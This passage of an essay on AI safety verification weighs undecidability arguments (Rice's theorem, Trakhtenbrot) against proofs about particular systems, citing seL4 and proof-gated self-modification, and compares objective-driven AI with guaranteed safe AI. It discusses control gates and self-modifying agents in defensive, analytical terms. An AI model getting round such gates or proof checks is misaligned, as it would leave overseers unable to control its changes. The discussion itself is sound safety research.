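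The revision gives up some of the original ambition. Verifying a cryptographic library makes society safer against attacks by AI, but it doesn't prove anything about what a general-purpose agent will do. However, formal specifications have already worked in cybersecurity. In a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter that carries a crew. The work needed for such proofs has grown quickly with the size of the system, and the programme's researchers are counting on AI to change this.

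### Undecidability

A different objection is that no amount of computing power could verify a general AI system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) begins its argument with Rice's theorem. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

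The proof uses an agent that first runs an arbitrary program M and then does something unsafe if M finishes. This agent is safe exactly when M never finishes. An algorithm that judged every agent correctly could therefore determine whether every program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The general problem is undecidable, but designers don't have to judge every program. They can build one for which they have a proof and refuse to run anything else. For example, a one-line proof shows that a counter that starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 2 will never show an odd number, even over infinitely many steps.

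Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version of this reply by Melo and colleagues, who would restrict advanced AI to finite systems that are guaranteed to halt. He accepts that a safety property of one fixed, finite system is decidable, although checking it may take impossibly long. But he argues that this isn't enough, for two reasons. First, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. Second, a general AI may modify itself, and no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next modification will keep it safe.

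Both arguments again concern every system, but an engineer who wants to certify one data centre doesn't need a statement about all finite structures. For self-modification, designers can require a proof of safety before the system installs any change. This check will reject some safe changes because nobody can find a proof for them, but it will never accept an unsafe one if the proofs are sound and their premises are true.

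Gumbau Mezquita already classes such checks, along with shields and isolation, as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. He is right, but his theorems don't measure how large the sacrifice has to be. The seL4 kernel shows that it is possible to prove properties of a general system. It runs other people's programs, including ones whose behaviour nobody can predict, and engineers proved properties of the kernel without first working out what all those programs would do. A gate around a general agent could work similarly, as long as the unsafe set can be expressed in terms of what passes through the gate.

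Undecidability is therefore a good reason not to expect a universal safety checker, but a weaker reason to give up on proofs about particular systems. It has no bearing on whether those systems' specifications are right.

### Who writes the safety terms

| | Objective-driven AI | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety terms | The agent's engineers, much as legislators write laws | Specialists and AI systems, ideally following public deliberation |
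| Where the terms apply | Inside the planner, to each plan it considers | In a proof about the agent, or in a gate around it |
| How people find mistakes in them | Mainly by testing and gradual refinement, as with aircraft | Mainly by auditing, comparing candidates and searching for counterexamples |
| What happens if they omit a harm | The agent may choose a plan that causes it | The proof succeeds anyway |

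The two programmes could work together, because a planner with explicit guardrails should be easier to verify than a network that produces actions directly. Guaranteed safe AI has the more developed account of where safety terms should come from and who should approve them. LeCun has said more about how an agent might use these terms, but comparatively little about how to write them.

For a few narrow tasks, the premise that the safety terms are right is already plausible. Translating software is perhaps the best case, because the old program serves as the specification, and its owners have often used it for years and know its faults. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention computers that require the correct credentials to log in, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. These specifications are short and close to what people mean, but they still have gaps. Someone who steals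 a password has the correct credentials, and a synthesiser's list won't include a pathogen that nobody has identified.

LeCun expects world models to be useful for controlling industrial processes and robots, and for treating patients. In a chemical plant, engineers usually know the pressure and temperature at which a vessel becomes dangerous, so they can write those limits as guardrails before the agent runs. Guardrails for medical treatment would be harder to write because some harms, such as dependence on painkillers, are delayed.
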